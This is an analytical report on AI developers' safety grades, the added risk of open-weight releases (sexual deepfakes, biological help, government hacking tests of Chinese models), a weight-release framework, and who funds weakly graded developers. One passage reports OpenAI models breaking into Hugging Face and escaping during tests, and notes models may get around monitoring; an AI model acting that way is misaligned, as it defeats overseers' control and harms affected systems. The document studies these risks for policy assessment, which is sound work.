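The grades warrant some caution because the Future of Life Institute says in its summary that it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and some reviewers are campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation. Reviewers who expect a catastrophe will probably grade harshly, but that would lower every company's grade. Anthropic may therefore deserve better than a C+, but there is less reason to doubt that it deserves a better grade than xAI.

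The reviewers' views could affect Mistral's place in the order, because they marked it down partly for its leaders playing down the most extreme risks. Someone who agrees with Mistral about those risks would call this a difference of opinion rather than a safety failure. Mistral's other problems don't depend on that dispute. It has no published safety framework, reported no tests for dangerous abilities in its flagship model, and did badly on the safety benchmarks.

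Reviewers also had a lot of discretion, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how closely they agreed. If four reviewers graded a domain and one changed a C to an F, the company's score would fall by half a point in that domain and by about 0.08 overall. That is enough to turn a bare pass into a fail, but far too little to explain the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI.

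Chinese companies are harder to grade because national practices differ. American developers publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers must register their algorithms and pass security assessments before offering a service to the public. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. A Chinese company may therefore see little need for its own safety framework, and the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law so they could take this into account.

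Chinese customs can excuse a company for lacking a safety framework, but not for lacking tests. According to the same summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a company can comply with the law without testing for them. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests of GLM-5 before release. Chinese customs also can't explain why xAI, an American company, and Mistral, a French one, did badly.

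Open-weight developers are also at a disadvantage on the indicator that measures whether a company prevents people from removing safeguards by further training. Nobody can yet prevent this reliably once the weights are public. The danger is real, but the score partly reflects the decision to publish the weights rather than the care the developer took beforehand.

The index also leaves out everything after 3 June 2026, including the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's two pauses and its cancelled release, and Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3. Some of these would probably raise a company's grade and others lower it.

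### The view that no developer is careful enough

Some reviewers think the ranking matters less than the low marks of the top-ranked companies. In a statement from the Future of Life Institute, Krueger called the companies' "lack of progress towards credible AI Safety plans" scandalous. Russell said companies had backed away from promises to release new systems only with adequate safety measures, and were now planning to release them even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Another reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which a company advertises its product as safer than the alternatives even though it differs only marginally on the largest risks.

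Two people who resigned from leading companies in the autumn of 2026 made similar criticisms. Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he left Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

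Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei called for developers to slow down four days after Coxon's post.

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wants the leading companies to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant. He also told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken'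 tech culture*).

Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment. He wrote that finding problems by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that he pointed to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Its actions since the summer give that reply some support. It has paused training, extended its monitoring and cancelled a release.

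Robinson's criticism raises a problem for judging companies by their documents. He led the writing of the kind of report that earns a company good marks for risk assessment, and he still thought that OpenAI took too little care. A long system card can accurately describe tests that the company rushed.

However, Coxon and Robinson were judging their employers against what they thought the danger required, not against xAI or Mistral. An employee can be right that Anthropic takes unacceptable risks even if Anthropic takes far more care than its competitors. Public resignations are also a poor way to compare companies, because a developer with hardly any safety staff has few people who could resign in protest.

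The difference is one of degree, as the critics say, but it can still matter a great deal. Suppose a model can give a novice working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. A company that has had biologists question the model has a good chance of discovering this before release, while a company that has run no such tests may find out only afterward, from news reports. The difference is much smaller for the danger that most worries Coxon, a superintelligent system that nobody can control, because the reviewers found no credible plan for it at any of the nine companies.

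How much care a company needs also depends on what it builds. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in the major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks for some of them for less than $50 a run. A company with a model like that can do more testing than Mistral and still pose a greater danger. The index doesn't reflect this because it measures how carefully companies behave, not how much harm their models could do.

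## Does open release without strong safeguards add danger?

Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because of what the model can do. A weaker model can also be dangerous if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, but how much danger it adds depends partly on what people could already do without it. If a criminal can find the same instructions in a library book, a model that repeats them adds little danger. Arguments about open weights are therefore often about this added danger, called marginal risk.

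### The marginal-risk test

The test builds on a framework from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024). The assessor first names a specific threat, including who might carry it out, and lists the means the attacker already has and the defences that stand in the way. The assessor then estimates how much the release would help the attacker despite those defences, and weighs this against the benefits people would lose if the developer withheld the model.

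The table applies the test to two very different threats.

| Step | Sexual deepfakes | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone makes a realistic sexual image of a classmate or a child | Someone with basic scientific training makes a known pathogen |
| Existing means | Photo-editing software, older open image models, hosted services with weak filters | Textbooks, web searches, hosted models that refuse some questions, older open models |
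| Existing defences | Criminal law, removal by websites, databases of known abuse images | Screening of DNA orders, the difficulty of laboratory work, disease surveillance, stockpiled vaccines |
| What the release adds | Unlimited images made in private, with no filter and no account to close | Answers to every follow-up question, with no refusals and nobody monitoring |
| Benefits lost by withholding | Image tools for artists, film-makers and small businesses | Research tools for biologists, especially those who can't send their data to a hosted model |

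Some defences remain more effective than others after an open release. A company that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one wherever the customer got the idea. Websites find many abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, but a newly generated image isn't in the database.

Developers can often leave out a dangerous ability and release the rest of the model, so the benefits lost by withholding are easy to exaggerate. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining far better than models patched afterwards, and did equally well on unrelated tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe filtering as ten times more effective than defences added after training, but warn that it may also remove useful abilities. Such a loss might affect a virologist but probably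 not a translator.

Estimating how much danger a release adds is the hardest step, because the estimate depends on what the release is compared with. Zhang notes that assessors need a shared baseline and often struggle to establish one. A new open-weight model may help an attacker much more than a web search does, but hardly more than an open-weight model released a month earlier.

Developers that always make the second comparison can approve every release while the total danger grows. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous model did. After ten releases, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, although each developer could truthfully say that its model added little. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation, and Tse and colleagues want developers to check for it periodically.

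### Documented harm from open image models

The best-documented harm from open models involves sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images of children and works to have them removed, studied one dark-web forum for *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). Users posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. They found offenders running openly available image software on their own computers, where no company could see what they asked for.

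The foundation also found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, though this count doesn't separate videos made with open models from those made with hosted ones.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image models that someone had adapted to depict a particular real person. Of these, 96 per cent depicted women, and users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times in total. The download count doesn't measure how many images people made, or how many were sexual. But it does show how open release spreads an ability, because one person with some skill can adapt a model and thousands of people without that skill can then use it.

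Hosted services can cause the same kind of harm, as the reports about xAI's Grok showed, but they can mark their images as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run open-weight models can leave out such marks, which makes it harder for the police to tell whether a picture shows a real child who needs help.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that open image models have added to the harm from sexual images made without consent, but not to say by how much. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. A new image model adds less harm than the first ones did, because offenders already have those, but it could still add some if it made more realistic images or longer videos.

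### Tests of help with biological weapons

Evidence about the danger of biological weapons has to come from tests rather than from counting attacks, because a single attack could be a catastrophe.

To estimate the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss's weights, OpenAI adapted the model for biological and hacking misuse before releasing it in August 2025, then compared its performance with that of existing open and closed models. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

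Bengio and colleagues emphasise the study's finding that the adapted versions did not reach OpenAI's High threshold, while Zhang emphasises its conclusion that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. Both can be true, because a model can be slightly more useful than its open competitors and still fall short of the threshold. The added risk from releasing gpt-oss was probably small, since those competitors were already available, though OpenAI was judging its own model.

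A model that answers questions well may still be little help with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

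This trial is the most direct evidence that AI gave novices less practical help than written tests suggest. But only about nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested novices, whereas OpenAI's High threshold concerns people with basic technical training, who might make better use of good advice.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones are more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An equally capable open-weight model would offer the same help to users whom no one monitors.

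The added biological risk is therefore more uncertain than it would appear from the novice trial alone. Repeating the trial with current models and trained participants would reduce the uncertainty. Government tests of the newest Chinese open-weight models don't reduce it, because the published results are about hacking.

### Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

The British institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested several Chinese open-weight models. They use two main kinds of test. In one, the model attempts short tasks, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In the other, it tries to take over a simulated company network, called a cyber range, by itself.

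AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest needed more than ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. On these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the cyber ranges, where it matched a model almost seven months older.

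Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test of Moonshot's new model. In December, AISI compared the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on new ranges. The table combines the main results.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in browser software | GLM-5.2: 24%; Kimi K3: 32% | Top American models: 76.2% on average |
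| Full control of the target on ExploitBench | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network | GLM-5.2: step 11 on average; Kimi K3: step 17 | Most capable American models: step 28.5 on average |
| "Doing Life", a newer and smaller network | Kimi K3.1 Pro: finished 3 of 10 attempts | Mythos 5: finished 2 of 10 |
| A harder version of "Doing Life" | Kimi K3.1 Pro: finished once | Mythos 5: came close but did not finish |
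| "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest network | Kimi K3.1 Pro: did not finish | Mythos 5: did not finish; GPT-6 Astra did |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average of 76.2 per cent. In July, supporters of open release could reasonably have cited these scores as evidence that Chinese models added little danger. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench, and an attack that only crashes a browser is much less useful to a criminal. But it finished "The Last Ones", which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

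By December the argument was much weaker. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) adds that each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi had three successes and Mythos 5 had two. That difference is too small to show that Kimi is better, but the results suggest that the models are close.

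The open-weight models' safeguards hardly affected the tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and AISI didn't have to modify it. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. Stronger refusals would have made less difference than in a hosted model, because people can remove safeguards from open weights.

The evaluators turned off the American models' safeguards for the Kimi K3 comparison, but customers get those models with safeguards on. The scores therefore understate how much more an open-weight model helps an attacker whose requests a hosted model would refuse.

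In other ways the tests may overstate the danger. The simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, and "The Last Ones" has no penalty for setting off alarms and was built with a route to the target. AISI cautions that success on its new ranges doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network, but many small businesses and local clinics don't have one.

### Moonshot's choice of baseline

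Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing hacking-related material from its training data and reinforcement learning exercises while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own hacking test, the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, and it later matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Filtering therefore reduced the danger, but the model was still at least as dangerous as the open-weight models people already had.

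Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk argument with the best model anywhere as its baseline. Kimi K3.1 Pro meets that standard because GPT-6 Astra completed a network that Kimi could not.

Most criminals can't use Mythos freely, so a fairer baseline for judging added danger is what attackers could already use without safeguards, including earlier open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. AISI's results suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro added meaningfully to what was already available to them. Moonshot points out that defenders can use the same weights to find and fix flaws in their own software, so the net effect also depends on whether defenders act before attackers do.

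Open-weight models can also harm people who use them honestly. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It warned that the models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. The committee wants the United States to build its own alternative, so it has a political reason to emphasise these risks. Tse and colleagues add that a flaw in a popular model can spread to every product built on it.

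### The lag between open and closed models

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on the ability and the date. Using data from 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the lag in general ability at less than a year. AISI's trends report gives a more recent range of four to eight months. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in July 2026.

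The December results suggest that the hacking lag has stayed about the same. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months later.

Supporters of open release can argue that it is safer because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. When a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw, its developer can give security teams access first. Attackers can't use a later open-weight model with the same ability to exploit flaws that have already been fixed. If the lag were several years, most organisations could prepare, and an open release would add little danger.

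The same reasoning supports caution when the lag is short. A large bank may be able to fix its systems in five months, but a hospital may have to wait years to replace an old scanner. As the lag shrinks, each open release reaches more people who have not had time to prepare, so the decision to publish matters more. If an open-weight model took the lead, defenders would have no advance notice. Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier is therefore valuable, even though its baseline is too generous.

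Open-weight models can also make attacks cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but a criminal who attacks thousands of small companies may prefer a cheap model that succeeds occasionally.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it Critical. If the lag remains between four and seven months, an open-weight model as good at hacking would appear between January and April 2027. Past lags may not predict future ones, because developers may filter their data more heavily or withhold weights. Still, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models sometime in 2027.

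### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for deciding when to release model weights. It covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models available, so it does not apply to most open releases.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together, including the deployment environment and the threat source. The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model and the oversight they are under. After an open release, that could be anything from a hospital to a criminal's laptop. The threat source is anyone or anything that might cause harm, such as a malicious user, a careless business or a fault in the model itself. Ordinary users count as a threat even if they can't modify a model, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model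 with them.

The enabling capability is what the model can do to make the harm possible. Developers of open-weight models should measure this both in the version they plan to release and in versions a well-resourced attacker could make from it. Societal resilience is how well a society can resist the harm and recover from it. A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together create more risk than society can absorb. A model might therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable once most companies have fixed the flaws it could exploit.

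The framework sets lower triggers for extra safeguards on open-weight models because a developer loses control of weights once they are published. For example, if a hosted model needs extra safeguards when it can complete half the steps of a certain attack, an open-weight model might need them when it can complete a third. Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower the trigger should be, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This flexibility is sensible when the evidence is uncertain, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has judged correctly.

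The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Scrutiny also depends on marginal risk. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs an outside audit, while one far behind them needs only lighter checks.

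The framework does not cover loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Tse and colleagues explain that there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this worse than closed release does. The known escapes support this claim to some extent, since the models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI and were running in its own tests.

But the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because this has hardly been studied. OpenAI could halt its escaped models, but no developer can shut down every copy of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues also note that businesses that build on open weights inherit any ability the model has to get around monitoring, though open weights also let many more researchers look for such faults. Tse and colleagues plan to add loss of control if evidence emerges that open release increases it.

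Z.ai does not appear to have applied the framework to a release yet. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai published the model's weights on 28 August, about three months before the framework came out.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, citing the model card, that the model's hacking ability developed faster than Z.ai expected. It scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 but still behind both closed models. These are Z.ai's own figures, but UK AISI and CAISI got almost the same ExploitBench result for GLM-5.2.

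According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. People who run the weights privately can bypass all three safeguards. For its next major release, Z.ai could show that it was following the framework by publishing what the model can do after hostile modification, which zone Z.ai chose and why.

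## Who funds developers with weak safety records, and on what grounds?

Z.ai's shares were worth about $95 billion in June 2026, a month before the company got a D- in the AI Safety Index. Developers with lower grades and companies that advertise few restrictions have also raised large sums. The table lists the main deals since 2025. A valuation is the price that a deal implies for the whole company, not the amount the company receives.

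| Developer | Date | Sum | Valuation | Named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Research | April 2025 | $50 million | $1 billion, measured in tokens | Paradigm |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | $230 billion (expected) | Valor Equity Partners, Fidelity, Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Nvidia, Cisco and others |
| xAI | February 2026 | Merger | $250 billion | SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | June 2026 | About 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About $59 billion | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and outside investors |
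| Venice | July 2026 | $65 million | $1 billion | Dragonfly, Coinbase Ventures, F-Prime Capital and others |
| Moonshot AI | July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | Backers over several rounds include Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and China Mobile |
| Nous Research | October 2026 | $90 million | $1.5 billion | Nvidia, Microsoft's M12, Samsung, Menlo Ventures and others |
| DeepSeek | October 2026, nearly complete | About 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) | Not reported | Tencent, CATL |

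The index doesn't grade Moonshot, Venice or Nous, but they are relevant here. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in the British institute's hacking tests, and Venice and Nous offer models that seldom refuse.

### xAI and its merger with SpaceX

xAI set out to raise $15 billion in January and ended with $20 billion. Its press release, which appeared in StorageNewsletter's *xAI Raises $20B Series E* (2026), emphasised computing capacity. Nvidia and Cisco were helping xAI build "the largest GPU clusters in the world", meaning groups of the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia makes such chips, so it had a reason to invest besides xAI's prospects. It had planned to contribute up to $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), and xAI could spend that money on Nvidia's own products.

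xAI didn't disclose how much each investor paid or how much of the total was debt. Some of the $20 billion may therefore have come from lenders, who need a borrower to repay them but don't need it to grow quickly.

xAI announced the round on 6 January 2026, the same day Fortune published an account of Grok making sexual images of real people without their consent. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*, wrote that the investment "shows where priorities lie". But the deal had taken months to arrange, so most of the investors had probably decided before that report appeared. Their response to earlier problems is better evidence of their priorities. They offered xAI more than it had asked for, even though it had been public knowledge since July 2025 that Grok had produced antisemitic messages and that Grok 4 lacked a safety report.

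In February Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Because Musk ran both companies, the rise in xAI's price since January doesn't show that outside investors had overlooked the scandal. He justified the merger by the need for computing capacity, saying that "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale", according to ICTbusiness' *Musk Consolidates Assets; SpaceX Acquires xAI*.

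SpaceX then had to publish its accounts because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* reports that its AI unit, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate the unit would take in about $3.3 billion a year, so the merger had valued it at roughly 76 times its annual revenue. SpaceX as a whole lost $4.9 billion in 2025. Axios concluded that the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX wanted depended on hopes of growth and on "investor servility to Musk". A kinder explanation is that investors expected Musk to repeat the success of his rocket and car companies.

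Rogers (2026), in *SpaceX's AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*, reports that revenue in the segment, which SpaceX calls Super Intelligence, rose by more than 800 per cent in the third quarter. Grok may have contributed little to this growth. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, or $3.75 billion a quarter, which is more than four times what the whole AI unit earned at the start of the year. If SpaceX counts those payments in its AI segment, Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, is now a major source of income for a company with an F. Shareholders who wanted a stake in AI may instead have bought into a business that rents out computing capacity.

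### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, report that its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion yuan of the first 50 billion himself, which helped him keep control. According to a source they spoke to, Liang told investors in an online meeting that he wanted DeepSeek to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else. He repeatedly said that he was pursuing artificial general intelligence. The outside investors were therefore funding Liang's research programme, with little power to change it.

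By October DeepSeek was close to finishing a second round, twice as large. *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the company raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors. This time Liang had sales to show investors, and he told them that DeepSeek's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $1 billion, more than double the figure a few months earlier.

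Moonshot's valuation rose even faster. It had just completed a round at $20 billion when it opened another at $31.5 billion, according to a June report by the Chinese business site TMTPost, *Kimi估值升至315亿美元*. Moonshot hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion. It released its K3 model during the fundraising and raised $3.5 billion, which brought its valuation to $35 billion. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, attributes the demand to K3, which came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

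Moonshot's valuation rose even after a White House official accused it of training K3 on Nvidia chips that American rules restrict. By September the company was worth $50 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares in Hong Kong, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The accusation threatens investors' money more directly than a weak safeguard does, because Moonshot could lose customers and suppliers over it.

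Some investors may also want China to have its own AI industry. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, has invested in Moonshot, and Moonshot moved its legal home from offshore to mainland China to get approval for the share sale. But the evidence for a national motive is mixed. People had speculated that a Chinese state fund for the chip industry would lead DeepSeek's first funding round, but Liang led it instead. National ambitions aren't confined to China, since Qatar's state investment fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, put money into xAI.

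### Venice and Nous Research

Venice and Nous are different because the lack of restrictions is part of what they offer. Venice raised its first outside money in July 2026, in a $65 million round led by Dragonfly, a firm that specialises in cryptocurrency. SiliconANGLE reports that Venice had been profitable since the first quarter, while many AI companies were losing money, and that its staff had grown from about 15 to 45 in a year. Venice plans to use the money to buy chips instead of renting them.

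Venice's founders mostly talk to the press about surveillance, but customers buy the privacy and the weaker filters together. Some users may want frank answers about their health that nobody else can read, and others may want something that ChatGPT refuses to write. It's impossible to tell from Venice's growth which group is larger. A rival with the same privacy and ordinary refusals would help, because users who cared only about privacy could switch to it.

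Paradigm, another cryptocurrency investor, supplied almost all of the $50 million that Nous raised in April 2025. It is the only investor in these deals whose own explanation is on record. Arjun Balaji, a partner at Paradigm, said in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (Schwartz, 2025) that Nous offered "a powerful contrast to the closed, centralized efforts from incumbent labs". He was praising openness and shared control, and did not mention refusals.

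Paradigm was also investing in Nous's plan to train models on spare chips all over the world, instead of in one data centre, and to pay the chips' owners in cryptocurrency. If this worked, Nous could get computing capacity without building a data centre, and cryptocurrency investors would have a new use for their technology. The $1 billion was a token valuation, meaning it was based on a cryptocurrency that Nous might issue, though Nous hadn't yet decided whether to do so. Paradigm had an incentive to look for such projects, since it had signalled a move towards AI after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange it had invested in.

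By October 2026 Nous had attracted investors from well outside cryptocurrency. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, reports that the new money will pay for a business version of Nous's free AI agent, also called Hermes. Companies will be able to choose models by price and purpose and keep their use of AI private. A business could want all of these ordinary commercial features without wanting a model that helps with crimes.

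Venice and Nous have together raised about $225 million, including some $20 million that Nous got from early backers. That is just over 1 per cent of what xAI raised in January alone.

### How a developer earns money from free weights

Anyone can download K3, but investors still value its maker, Moonshot, at $50 billion, mainly because most customers can't run the model themselves. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A small company that wants to use K3 for an hour a day could either buy or rent a rack of expensive chips or pay Moonshot a little for each request.

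Most of the income therefore comes from hosted access, where businesses and software developers pay to use the models through a programming interface. DeepSeek earns most of its revenue this way, and Moonshot more than 70 per cent. TMTPost reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $300 million in mid-June. The free weights help to sell the paid service, because programmers can try the model, write tools for it and recommend it to their employers at no cost to the company.

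The weakness of this business model is that other companies can host the same weights. A cloud provider that didn't pay to train K3 can charge less for it than Moonshot and still make a profit. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) calls open-weight AI "a hard way to make money". Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of their revenue from hosting K3. It will probably have to offer them something they can't download, such as engineering help or early access to the next model.

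Liang told investors that DeepSeek had raised its prices without losing customers. He had an interest in saying so, but if he is right, developers can charge for reliable service even when the model is free.

A developer can also give away a program and sell a version with extra features. Nous published its agent in February 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, and reports that people have copied it more than 24 million times. Few of them have paid, but Nous can offer the business version to companies whose employees already use the free one. Venice sells subscriptions and hosted access to open-weight models that other developers trained and gave away. It also has a cryptocurrency, VVV, that developers can lock up to reserve computing capacity. Not having to pay for training those models probably helps explain Venice's early profit.

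A developer can run any of these businesses and still test a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July, so it could sell access for more than a week before anyone could download the model. A developer whose main income comes from hosted access can use such a delay for testing, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and keep that income.

### Stated and inferred reasons

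The table sorts the reasons for these investments by the evidence for them.

| Reason | Example | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and revenue | DeepSeek's and Moonshot's rising sales | Stated by the companies to investors |
| Computing capacity | xAI's chip clusters, Venice's plan to own its chips | Stated by the companies |
| A founder's record | Musk at SpaceX, Liang at DeepSeek | Inferred |
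| Customers whom mainstream services refuse | Venice's weaker filters | Venice advertises the filters; investors' interest in them is inferred |
| Privacy | Venice, Hermes for Businesses | Stated by the companies |
| National independence in AI | China Mobile's stake in Moonshot | Inferred |
| Cheap adoption through open weights | Kimi K3, DeepSeek's models | Inferred |
| Ideology | Paradigm's investment in Nous | Stated by the investor |

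Nearly all the stated reasons come from companies seeking money, and a company will tell investors whatever it expects them to like. The pitches are therefore some evidence of what investors want. If investors were looking for developers that skip safety tests, companies might advertise how quickly they release models and how little they spend on checking them. DeepSeek and Moonshot told investors about sales, and xAI's announcement was about chips. This evidence is limited, though, because an investor who liked weak safety would have good reason not to say so.

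Valuations also suggest that investors care most about growth. Moonshot's June valuation of $31.5 billion was about 105 times its annual revenue. DeepSeek's valuation that month was 59 times the revenue it didn't reach until September. Investors who pay such prices expect the company to become many times larger, and a model close to the best in the world is the strongest reason to think it will.

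### Valuations beside safety grades

If investors penalized weak safety, companies with better safety grades should be worth more, other things being equal. The table shows the three low-graded developers alongside a separate valuation from 2026.

| Company | Safety Index grade | Score | Valuation | How the price arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | $95 billion, June 2026 | Share price |
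| xAI | F | 0.65 | $250 billion, February 2026 | Merger with another Musk company |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | $59 billion, June 2026 | Private round led by its founder |

Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud don't belong in such a comparison, because the share prices of Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba mostly reflect their advertising, shopping and other businesses.

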